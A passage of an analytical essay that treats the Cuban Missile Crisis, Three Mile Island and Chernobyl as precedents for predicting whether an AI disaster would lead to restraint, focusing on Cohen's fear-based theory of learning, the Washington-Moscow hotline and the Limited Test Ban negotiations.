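# Nuclear crises and accidents that produced restraint, as precedents for AI

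## The crises, the accidents and the competing lessons drawn from them

Governments or industries have accepted new limits after a small number of nuclear emergencies, three of which are cited most often. Soon after confronting each other in the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link between their capitals and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), many countries built few reactors or none for a long period. People who write about artificial intelligence cite these cases to predict how a serious AI accident would affect policy, but they draw opposite lessons from them.

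Restraint here means a limit that a government, a group of rivals or an industry accepts on what it builds, tests or risks. Escalation means responding to a crisis with more weapons, faster development or greater readiness to use force.

In a nuclear test, a country sets off a nuclear device to find out whether the design works and how powerful it is. A test in the open air throws radioactive particles, called fallout, high into the atmosphere, where the wind carries them until they settle or come down with the rain, sometimes very far away. A wrecked reactor can also produce fallout, without any nuclear explosion. The core of a reactor holds its fuel in thin metal tubes, and radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the reactor has shut down. Water normally carries that heat away. If this cooling fails, the tubes burst and the fuel begins to melt, which is called a core meltdown.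 Whether a meltdown harms anyone outside the plant depends largely on the containment, the gas-tight shell around the reactor.

### The three events

In July 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to put nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter a US invasion. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. All the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, in return for a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that US missiles would leave Turkey. Enemy fire killed one person, the pilot Rudolph Anderson, whose plane Soviet officers in Cuba shot down against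 Khrushchev's orders, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. Kennedy told his brother that the risk of nuclear war was between one in three and even, an estimate that Allison (2022) repeats with approval in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. The Soviet force had also brought 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for battlefield use, and US intelligence detected none of them. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that collects declassified documents, concludes that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have fired some at a US landing, although on 27 October Moscow forbade their use without orders. That same night Valentin Savitsky, captain of the submarine B-59, surfaced amid American searchlights and warning fire, took it for an attack and reportedly called for his nuclear torpedo. A senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, saw that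 the Americans were only signalling and calmed him down. The evidence for Savitsky's order is second-hand. The National Security Archive (2022) notes that the men who reported it did not witness the exchange, and that Arkhipov, who did, avoided the subject in his one public account.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators, misled about how much water the system held, cut back the emergency supply, and roughly half the core melted. The accident did not become a disaster mainly because the containment held. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates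 that the two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. Many people were still frightened, and about 140,000 left their homes, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance. Officials had contradicted one another in public, and *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-accident at a reactor, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), by the commission's own historian, describes a severe crisis that gave local people good reason for alarm but released far too little radiation to seriously threaten their health.

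The Chernobyl accident began with a test of whether Unit 4 could power its own cooling during the short gap between losing mains supply and starting the diesel generators. The test team had not coordinated properly with the people responsible for reactor safety, and the reactor's design was prone to instability. On 26 April 1986 the power surged, explosions destroyed the reactor, and a graphite fire helped to drive radioactive material into the air for ten days. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) records that fallout spread across the whole northern hemisphere, but unevenly, because rain brought it down in some places and not in others. The agency counts 31 deaths from the accident and its immediate aftermath. The long-run toll is less certain. *Chernobyl* (2005), the World Health Organization's summary of a United Nations study, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000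 most exposed people. It reported that the authorities moved 116,000 people immediately and some 350,000 in all, and that there had been about 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer. A later UN study, described in UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site*, counted about 20,000 cases by 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and judged radiation the probable cause of a quarter of them. The Option Space concedes that nuclear accidents may not get much worse than this one.

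The main responses, with their dates:

| Event | What followed |
|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | April 1963: US missiles leave Turkey. June 1963: the two governments agree on the hotline, a direct text link between their leaders. August 1963: Limited Test Ban Treaty. |
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | December 1979: the US industry founds the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. 1980–84: US utilities cancel many planned reactors. 1982: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins safety reviews for countries that request them. |
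| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Within five months: two international conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance after them. Later: a world association of reactor operators on the American model. |

### Two kinds of restraint

Arguments from these cases often conflate two different things. One is agreement between rivals to limit or manage a contest in weapons, which produced the hotline and the test ban. Allison describes arms treaties as bargains in which each side gives up something it would otherwise have done, on condition that the other does the same. Such a bargain lasts only while both sides are willing to keep it. Each has to worry that the other will cheat, and a government that believes it could get ahead by leaving has a reason to leave.

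Nobody had to strike a bargain with an enemy in order to stop building reactors. A utility could cancel an order, a regulator could add a requirement and voters could reject a site, whatever the country next door was doing. The cost fell mostly at home, as electricity that people went without or got from some other fuel. (The conventions after Chernobyl fit neither description very well. Rival states signed them, but they committed themselves to warn and help one another, and not to build less of anything.)

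The two kinds of restraint are therefore likely to go wrong in different ways. An agreement between rivals may collapse or be too narrow to matter, while a halt to a civilian technology can outlast the reasons for it because no adversary is pushing against it. Overshoot is restraint that goes further or lasts longer than the danger justified, so that it does more harm than good. The response to Chernobyl provides a modest example, unrelated to reactor building. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that national authorities' emergency measures, some of which restricted food sales, were sometimes excessively cautious and caused unnecessary economic losses. WHO judged that the later relocations did little to reduce radiation exposure, while the people who had to move found the experience deeply traumatic. Officials made the early decisions with very little information, which made overshoot much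 harder to avoid at the time than to recognise afterwards.

### What people take the cases to show

The most familiar reading of the Cuban missile crisis is that coming close to nuclear war frightens leaders into restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it this way, as a near-miss that "opened the door to the arms control era". Others hold that crises intensify rivalry, because a government that has to back down in public resolves never to be so weak again, and its opponent concludes that strength worked.

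The Option Space newsletter takes the more conditional view that disasters lead to international agreements only where someone has already done the preparatory work. Among the disasters it compares, Three Mile Island led to no agreements, while Chernobyl led to two within months. It attributes the difference to the harm from Chernobyl, which plainly crossed borders, and to the existing IAEA, which had the Soviet Union as a member and a staff able to draft treaties.

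People who regard nuclear power as safe and useful take the reactor accidents as evidence that accidents freeze useful technology, and that the freeze may do more harm than the accident itself. Sceptics reply that the industry was already in decline and would have shrunk anyway. Walker gives them some support by showing that the national quarrel over nuclear power had turned bitter well before March 1979. But public hostility does not establish that orders were already falling, and only the construction record can show how much the accidents added to the decline.

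Some of these readings are compatible. The Cuban missile crisis could have made Kennedy and Khrushchev more careful and also led their generals to ask for more missiles. But it supports the expectation that an AI disaster would bring the United States and China to negotiate only if the leaders' caution had the stronger effect. Similarly, the halt in reactor construction supports the fear that one bad accident would shut down useful AI for a generation only if accidents caused the halt.

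### Why writers on AI turn to these cases

A warning shot is an event that shows a danger vividly without being the full catastrophe. The idea appeals to people who worry about extreme risks from AI because those risks are hard to picture. The Option Space sets out the usual argument that many officials will find such dangers too remote or too much like science fiction to act on until something concrete happens. Some people openly hope for a warning shot. The newsletter quotes John Sherman, a former public engagement director at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

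The Option Space uses the term more loosely, for anything that makes a future danger salient, including the discovery of the ozone hole and perhaps the release of ChatGPT. Some of the nuclear cases fit the stricter definition better than others. The missile crisis is close to a pure example, since the nuclear war it threatened did not happen. Three Mile Island frightened many people but physically harmed almost nobody. Chernobyl was about as bad as a reactor accident gets, so it is better evidence of what follows a disaster than of what follows a warning.

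*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw more broadly on nuclear history for advice about AI. They apply it to four problems: how societies first try to govern a transformative technology, how rival states manage its military and strategic risks, what international institutions and agreements might look like, and how a country should regulate safety at home. Most justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies could cause harm on a large scale and have civilian and military uses.

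They also list large differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software with uses across the economy. Private companies dominate its development, it changes quickly, and inspectors would find it much harder to track than uranium. There is also no agreement about its dangers comparable to the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. This helps explain much of the interest in warning shots, because an AI disaster is supposed to create that shared alarm.

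Hatz answers critics of the analogy by arguing that it can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from a bid for dominance. It also provides cautionary tales, such as the Baruch Plan, the early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. Finally, it widens the range of what people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

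That defence is persuasive, but it does not cover the claim about warning shots, that an AI disaster would lead to restraint. That claim is a prediction from past cases, so it matters a good deal how similar the cases are. Hatz reports that scholars in the field recognise that nobody can rerun history without the event in question, and that the sample is often a single case. The works in the review deal mostly with the 1940s, the IAEA, arms treaties and safety regulation, and Hatz discusses neither the missile crisis nor the two reactor accidents. Evidence on those three events has to come from people who have studied them directly, mainly historians, political scientists and economists.

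## The view that a brush with disaster teaches leaders restraint

Michael Cohen's *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) is the fullest attempt to explain how a near-disaster makes leaders more careful. Cohen, a political scientist, noticed that countries tend to make threats and stumble into crises in their first years as nuclear powers, then mostly stop. He thinks they stop because a near-disaster has badly frightened their leaders.

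### From overconfidence to fear

Cohen (2013), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?*, starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence. A government deters by threatening to retaliate if an opponent upsets the status quo, and compels by using threats to change the status quo, for instance to make an opponent give up territory. Nuclear weapons are good for deterring but poor for compelling, because a government that has put up with a situation for years will struggle to convince anyone that it would now risk annihilation to change it. Cohen cites a count of compellent threats between 1918 and 2001 by the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann, in which nuclear threats succeeded about 20% of the time, less often than conventional ones. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on bargaining in nuclear crises, also concludes that the weapons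 are of little use for coercion, and adds that leaders often decline to use them as leverage even when they face political defeat.

Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force* (2012), traces the overconfidence of leaders with new nuclear arsenals to three errors. They assume that such a destructive weapon must also give them great bargaining power. When an opponent gives way after a threat, they credit the threat, although the opponent may have had other reasons. They also recall their own threats much more readily than everything else that shaped the outcome, so they overestimate the chance that the next one will work. They keep making threats until an opponent's refusal to give way leads to a nuclear crisis.

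*Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) argues that a nuclear crisis makes a leader change course only if he comes to believe that nuclear war may be hours or days away. Reading history or having a healthy respect for the weapons is not enough. A leader who has felt that fear will afterwards avoid whatever seems likely to bring it back, including ultimatums, land grabs and small uses of force. He may still have the same aims, but he is no longer willing to run the risk.

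Fear makes people more careful only if they believe they have partial control over what happens. Someone who feels helpless has no reason to be careful, because he expects disaster whatever he does. Cohen compares him to a person facing a bear he cannot outrun. A leader who is certain he can call off a crisis at any moment also has little reason to avoid the next one. In Cohen's view, the leaders of nuclear powers usually fall somewhere in between, because they control their own weapons but not the enemy's.

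Cohen uses Fidel Castro as an example of fear without control. Castro could not fire the Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba or stop an American landing. On 27 October 1962 he expected an invasion within 24 to 72 hours. He wrote to Khrushchev that if it came, the Soviet Union should eliminate the danger for good, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be". Khrushchev attributed the letter to revolutionary passion, while Cohen attributes it to helplessness. Castro was both passionate and helpless, so the letter alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

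The argument also has a gap. If a lack of control merely weakens the effect of fear, a helpless leader should be about as willing to take risks as he was before, not more willing to start a nuclear war. To explain Castro's letter by his helplessness, Cohen needs another premise, such as that a doomed regime has nothing left to lose. He does sensibly conclude that no government should try to teach a rival caution by scaring it. A leader who thinks an enemy is about to destroy his regime is likely to feel that he has no control at all.

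### The laboratory evidence

The psychology comes largely from Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). They found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe choices, whereas angry people judged risks optimistically and preferred to gamble. The difference was much weaker when it was clear how certain or controllable an event was, which resembles Cohen's condition about partial control. A similar difference appeared in Americans' reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a study described in ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry thought further attacks less likely, and wanted tougher policies, than people who were mainly afraid. So even on Cohen's own evidence, a shock should teach caution only if it causes more fear than anger.

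Cohen acknowledges that these experiments differ greatly from a nuclear crisis. Researchers frightened participants with pictures of snakes or of the September 11 attacks, and ethics rules require the fear to wear off within hours or even minutes. He argues that the fear of imminent nuclear war must be far stronger and last far longer, which is plausible but impossible to test.

More seriously, a replication published since he wrote only partly supported Lerner and Keltner's findings. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the original four experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. They had some reason to doubt the original results. Certain p-values were 0.055 and 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and counted as significant only because Lerner and Keltner had used one-tailed tests. In the replication,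 the predicted pattern of optimism and pessimism held overall and for good events, but not for bad ones. Lu and colleagues also found no support for the link between emotion and risk preference, which they measured, as in the original, with a standard puzzle about a disease outbreak that tests whether people prefer a certain outcome or a gamble.

Cohen's theory depends most on fear changing a leader's risk preference. In 2013 he doubted that fear would change a leader's estimate of the chance of nuclear war, though his thesis had listed gloomier estimates of accidental escalation among fear's effects. He expected it to change the leader's willingness to take that chance. The replication does not refute him, because Lu and colleagues measured how fearful people are by temperament, not what a fright does to them, and left out the one experiment in which Lerner and Keltner had deliberately induced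 emotions. But the replication leaves the laboratory support rather thin, so the theory has to rest mainly on what leaders did.

### Khrushchev before and after

Cohen has the best evidence for Khrushchev, but also applies the theory to Mao Zedong and to Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan. Between 1958 and 1962 Khrushchev repeatedly threatened the Western powers to try to force American, British and French troops out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. The threats won him no concessions in 1959, and he tried again in 1961. According to his son Sergei, he had learned that merely mentioning nuclear missiles had a powerful effect. By Cohen's dating, though, the Soviet Union could not reliably hit the United States with missiles until 1959, and the first Berlin ultimatum came in November 1958. Khrushchev evidently became bold before he had that capability, which fits a theory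 about overconfidence better than one about new capabilities.

On 25 October 1962, during the blockade of Cuba, Khrushchev told his colleagues in the Presidium, the inner circle of the Soviet leadership, "We started out and then got afraid." Five days later he told the president of Czechoslovakia, "We were truly on the verge of war." In December he told an American visitor that "it would have been insane not to have been scared", and that he was glad of his fear if it had helped to avert a war. The December remark makes him look good, and by then he had a retreat to justify. His words to the Presidium are better evidence because he spoke them in private and while the danger lasted.

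Khrushchev's conduct also changed. He did not try to put missiles back into Cuba, he accepted the Western presence in Berlin, and he offered concessions in the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban. He also had the partial control that the theory requires. His forces in Cuba needed Moscow's permission to fire nuclear weapons, but they had shot down Anderson's plane against orders.

Khrushchev therefore fits the theory well, but he lost power in October 1964, only two years after the crisis. To explain restraint after that, Cohen has to assume that Khrushchev's successors had been frightened too. That is reasonable, since they came from the same small circle, but Cohen has much less evidence about their feelings.

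### Other explanations for the change

One alternative explanation is that the Americans had strengthened their military position so much that Khrushchev had no opportunities left. Cohen answers that Kennedy could not have stopped him from shipping missiles to Cuba again or issuing another ultimatum, and that the balance of forces hardly changed around the time he gave up. This shows that Khrushchev could still have tried, but not that he still expected to gain anything. Kennedy had just proved that he would find missiles in Cuba and insist on their removal, so even a calm Soviet leader might have concluded that a second attempt would fail. Cohen's best reply is that failure alone had not deterred Khrushchev over Berlin.

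Another possible explanation is that the mere existence of nuclear weapons makes leaders careful. Cohen rightly objects that this cannot explain a change in October 1962, because the Soviet Union had the weapons both before and after. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, use Soviet archives to offer a better version. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating reply.) They agree that Khrushchev's thinking changed but date the change to the mid-1950s. In 1954 he read an article by the physicist Igor Kurchatov and others, who warned that a nuclear war would annihilate the countries that fought it. He later recalled that he could not sleep for several days. The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb test, in November 1955, both excited and horrified the leadership, and in February 1956 Khrushchev publicly abandoned the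 doctrine that war with the capitalist powers was inevitable. In their account, he was prepared to bluster from then on but always meant to step back before anyone fired.

They apply this to Berlin too. In August 1961 Khrushchev built a wall around the western half of the city instead of trying to force the Western troops out, and by January 1962 he was telling the Presidium that he was content with the status quo. They write that he had ended up scaring himself by trying to scare the Americans. Cohen, by contrast, reports that a systematic search of the Soviet records found no sign that Khrushchev feared imminent nuclear war before 24 October 1962.

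Craig and Radchenko explain Khrushchev's behaviour during the missile crisis very well. He told his commander in Cuba on 22 October not to use nuclear weapons without permission, two days before the fright that Cohen describes, so some of his caution must have had another source. But Khrushchev had known since 1956 that nuclear war was unthinkable, and he still sent the missiles in 1962. Since that conviction did not keep him out of this crisis, it is hard to see why it would have kept him out of the next one. Cohen can explain why he avoided another crisis, but his account fits Berlin less well, because the pressure there had eased nine months too early for the missile crisis to have caused it. Cohen contends that Khrushchev still had designs on the city when he sent the missiles, and Craig and Radchenko note that he kept the question of a German treaty formally open until January 1963.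 By their account, however, the question had never regained the urgency of 1958–59.

A third alternative explanation is domestic politics, since Khrushchev may have made threats abroad to impress or outmanoeuvre rivals in Moscow. Cohen points out that Khrushchev was at the height of his power when his foreign policy was most dangerous, and that Kremlin politics changed much less than his policy did. This is a fair answer to the claim that weakness at home drove the threats, but it doesn't settle whether the retreat from Cuba damaged his standing among his colleagues so much that he could not gamble again.

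*Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate honours thesis, tests a similar list of explanations and adds the Soviet quarrel with China. Weil treats each year from 1955 to 1963 as a separate case and asks whether Khrushchev was mainly coercing the United States or accommodating it. He concludes that the missile crisis was a "formative event", a shock large enough to make a leader reconsider his beliefs. This classification of years is necessarily crude, and Weil acknowledges that Khrushchev often coerced and accommodated at once, and that Soviet negotiators were quite accommodating about a test ban throughout the Berlin crisis.

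Weil's more useful contribution is to distinguish learning from adapting. A leader who learns changes his mind about how the world works, while one who adapts keeps his beliefs and changes his tactics. In 1963 the two would have looked much the same from Washington. But the difference affects how long restraint lasts, because a leader who has only adapted may go back to making threats when his prospects improve.

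On balance, the evidence supports Cohen's view that the crisis made Khrushchev more careful. It does not show that he changed mainly out of fear, rather than because he learned that the Americans would not give way.

### The hotline

The crisis also showed that Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other, a fault unrelated to anyone's psychology. They had to rely on ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed messages by many hours (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). At the worst moment, Kennedy and his advisers had two letters from Khrushchev with contradictory terms and had to guess what Moscow intended. On 28 October, Khrushchev was so afraid of delay that he had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms broadcast uncoded over the radio, which is how Castro learned that the missiles were leaving.

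Miller traces the idea of a direct link to 1958, when it came to nothing. According to the US government's introduction to the *Memorandum of Understanding* that set up the hotline, both sides proposed better communications between heads of government in 1962, the Americans in April and the Soviets in July, months before the missiles were discovered. But both made these proposals in draft treaties for general and complete disarmament, which had no prospect of early agreement, and the Soviet Union would not separate the idea from the rest of its programme.

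After the crisis, Washington separated the proposed communications link from its larger scheme. On 12 December 1962 it gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper with several measures to reduce the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. Governments could adopt them together or one at a time. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the link, which surprised officials in Washington, who attributed the decision to the missile crisis. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the link went into operation on 30 August, ten months after Khrushchev's radio broadcast. Miller describes the June agreement as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries.

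The hotline, popularly imagined as a telephone, consisted of teleprinters, which typed out messages sent by telegraph, at each end of a cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Each side wrote in its own language, so Washington needed Russian machines and Moscow needed English ones, and the two governments swapped four sets of equipment without payment. Each government also made the coding tapes for its own messages and passed copies to the other through an embassy. The United States paid the rent on the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and they shared the cost of the middle.

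The hotline is the clearest example of a nuclear crisis exposing a fault that governments then repaired, but the repair required unusually small concessions. Neither Washington nor Moscow had to give up a weapon, a test or a base, and neither would have gained much by cheating, which probably explains why they agreed so quickly after years of fruitless talks on arms control. The hotline reduced the danger that a late or garbled message would start a war nobody wanted, but it did not limit what either side could build or say.

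The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. Neither used it in the tense weeks before the fighting, but they exchanged twenty messages once the war had begun. President Lyndon Johnson assured Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire, and the Americans explained their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean so that the Soviets would not misread them. On 10 June, however, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that Israel was still fighting in Syria despite Johnson's assurances. He threatened military action unless the war stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan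 Heights and was ready to stop.

The hotline's speed also caused a problem. Miller cites the historians Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who found that the leaders overlooked an important meeting between their diplomats in 1967 because ordinary reports arrived more slowly than hotline messages.

Kosygin's threat also counts against the idea that the fear of 1962 lasted. He had sat in the Presidium during the missile crisis, yet less than five years later he threatened to intervene in a war in which the Americans backed the other side. In Cohen's defence, Kosygin was trying to rescue beaten allies rather than seize anything new, and both governments stopped well short of fighting each other.

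Later leaders also used the link to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as he wrote in his memoirs. Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A fast, private line to an opponent works as well for delivering an ultimatum as for calming things down. Miller accepts that it can make a crisis worse, but still thinks it is worth having as insurance.

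Governments seem to find hotlines useful. Washington and Moscow have kept theirs running since 1963, adding satellites in the 1970s, fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008. France and Britain set up their own links with Moscow in 1966 and 1967, and India and Pakistan agreed on one in 2004. The worst weakness of the Washington-Moscow hotline is its physical vulnerability. In 1991 the strategic analyst Desmond Ball concluded that it could not be relied on to survive a large nuclear exchange, when the two leaders would most need it to agree on how to stop.

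## Whether the missile crisis produced the test ban, and what the ban restrained

On 5 August 1963, less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain. The hotline had not required them to give anything up, but the treaty banned all their nuclear tests except those underground. It is the best evidence that the missile crisis led to restraint. But the three governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and American diplomats had offered the Soviet Union almost the same text seven weeks before a spy plane photographed the missiles in Cuba.

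### Fallout, earthquakes and a near-agreement

Public alarm about testing grew sharply after Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific at the end of February 1954. Scientists had expected a force of 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died. The tests continued. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

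President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a halt to testing partly to improve America's image. He complained to his advisers in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases, a condition Washington was never going to accept. In March 1958 it stopped testing unilaterally and invited the other nuclear powers to follow. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with Khrushchev to ask scientists from both sides whether anyone could police a ban.

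The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors would check for a secret test. Still, the report encouraged Eisenhower enough that he offered a one-year halt to testing the day after they finished it. Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958, and all three countries soon stopped testing.

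Underground tests were the main difficulty, because on a seismograph they can look like small earthquakes. In January 1959 the Americans announced that their latest underground tests had shown that the two were much harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion and refused to discuss it. They were right to doubt the figures, because a US Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

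American opponents of a ban also worked out how a country might cheat. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that a bomb set off in a huge cavern would shake the surrounding rock far less than one packed tightly into the ground, an effect called decoupling. In theory, it could make a 100-kiloton explosion register as half a kiloton, which would be virtually undetectable. The physicist Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea for the government, could not fault the theory but thought the method impractical, since even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres.

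Eisenhower responded by setting the hardest cases aside, and in April 1959 he proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, up to a height of 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused and insisted on a ban on all tests. In February 1960 the Americans offered to ban tests in the air, under water and at high altitude, as well as underground tests above roughly 20 kilotons. This time the Soviet Union accepted, provided that all three powers also suspended smaller underground tests while their scientists studied how to detect them. Eisenhower agreed to a version of this condition.

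The leaders had only two large questions left to settle at a summit in Paris in May: how many inspections to allow each year and how long the suspension would last. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The rivals had therefore come close to a wider treaty than the one they eventually signed, more than two years before the Cuban crisis, but the U-2 crisis stopped them.

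### The argument over inspections

After that, the talks were mostly about how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. The table gives the number each side was prepared to accept.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from late in the year |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
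| 15 July 1963 | Ready to drop the question | None |

The original figure of 20 came from the idea of inspecting a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. Inspectors did not need to check every one, because a government that risked being caught would probably not cheat. The Western figure fell as research corrected the earthquake estimates.

Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

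The missile crisis at first seemed to soften the Soviet position on inspections. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) describes this in its official history as a political concession after the crisis, but it only restored what the Soviet Union had offered in July 1960 and withdrawn in late 1961. Khrushchev also seems to have thought he was accepting an American figure. He claimed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him up.

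When diplomats met in New York in January 1963, the Americans asked for eight to ten inspections. Kennedy had privately authorised them to settle for five, but the Soviet side would not go above three. James Goodby, an American diplomat who took part, told ADST, an oral history archive of US diplomats, that his side tried to find out what inspectors would be allowed to do before bargaining over the number of visits. The Soviet negotiators refused to discuss it. Goodby doubted that the US Senate, which has to approve treaties, would have accepted three.

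In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to the two or three inspections he had offered. He later withdrew even those. The disarmament agency's history places this after the treaty was signed, but a telegram quoted in the *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, shows that he did it on 15 July, at his first meeting with the American and British envoys.

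The two sides were only two or three inspection visits a year apart, but a little more goodwill would probably not have produced a complete ban, because their underlying concerns were much harder to compromise on. Khrushchev did not want foreigners travelling around his country at all, and Kennedy needed a treaty that sceptical senators would believe in.

Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for on-site inspections, because other countries can collect and analyse the fallout from an open-air test without visiting the site. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told Kennedy in July 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Khrushchev could keep inspectors out and the American weapons laboratories could keep working, which is a large part of why the compromise was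 possible and also why the ban restrained so little.

### Why Khrushchev accepted what he had refused

Eisenhower's 1959 proposal to ban atmospheric tests was the first of several similar offers. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an atmospheric ban without inspections in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed testing, and Khrushchev rejected it within days. That November the Soviet Union proposed banning tests in the air, in space and under water, on condition that everyone also suspend underground tests indefinitely. The Americans and the British rejected the proposal.

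On 27 August 1962 the Western governments presented two draft treaties, one comprehensive and one covering only those three environments. Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had written most of the limited draft that summer. The Soviet Union rejected both but accepted the limited one a year later, Goodby recalled, "with very minor changes".

The United States and the Soviet Union were already close to agreement before the missile crisis. In a letter to Kennedy dated 28 September 1962, Khrushchev (1962) wrote that he preferred a complete ban but was ready to sign one covering tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He added that it would be "incorrect" to leave the question of underground tests open, and he wanted a moratorium on them alongside the treaty. The Americans had refused any moratorium without verification since the Soviet Union broke the last one in 1961.

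Khrushchev sent the letter less than three weeks before the crisis began, when Soviet missiles were already on their way to Cuba, so he may have had other reasons for sounding agreeable. The letter also dealt with Cuba and Berlin. Even so, it repeated what his diplomats had proposed ten months earlier. In July 1963 he gave up the demand for a moratorium on underground tests, and any explanation of the treaty has to account for that concession.

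There is good evidence that the crisis made both leaders keener on an agreement. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev backed down, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Replying to the December offer in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that perhaps only people responsible for such weapons fully realised what the weapons could do. In their New Year message, the Soviet leaders connected the disaster they had just averted with the need to solve other urgent problems. Burr and Montford also judge that the danger increased both sides' interest in a ban.

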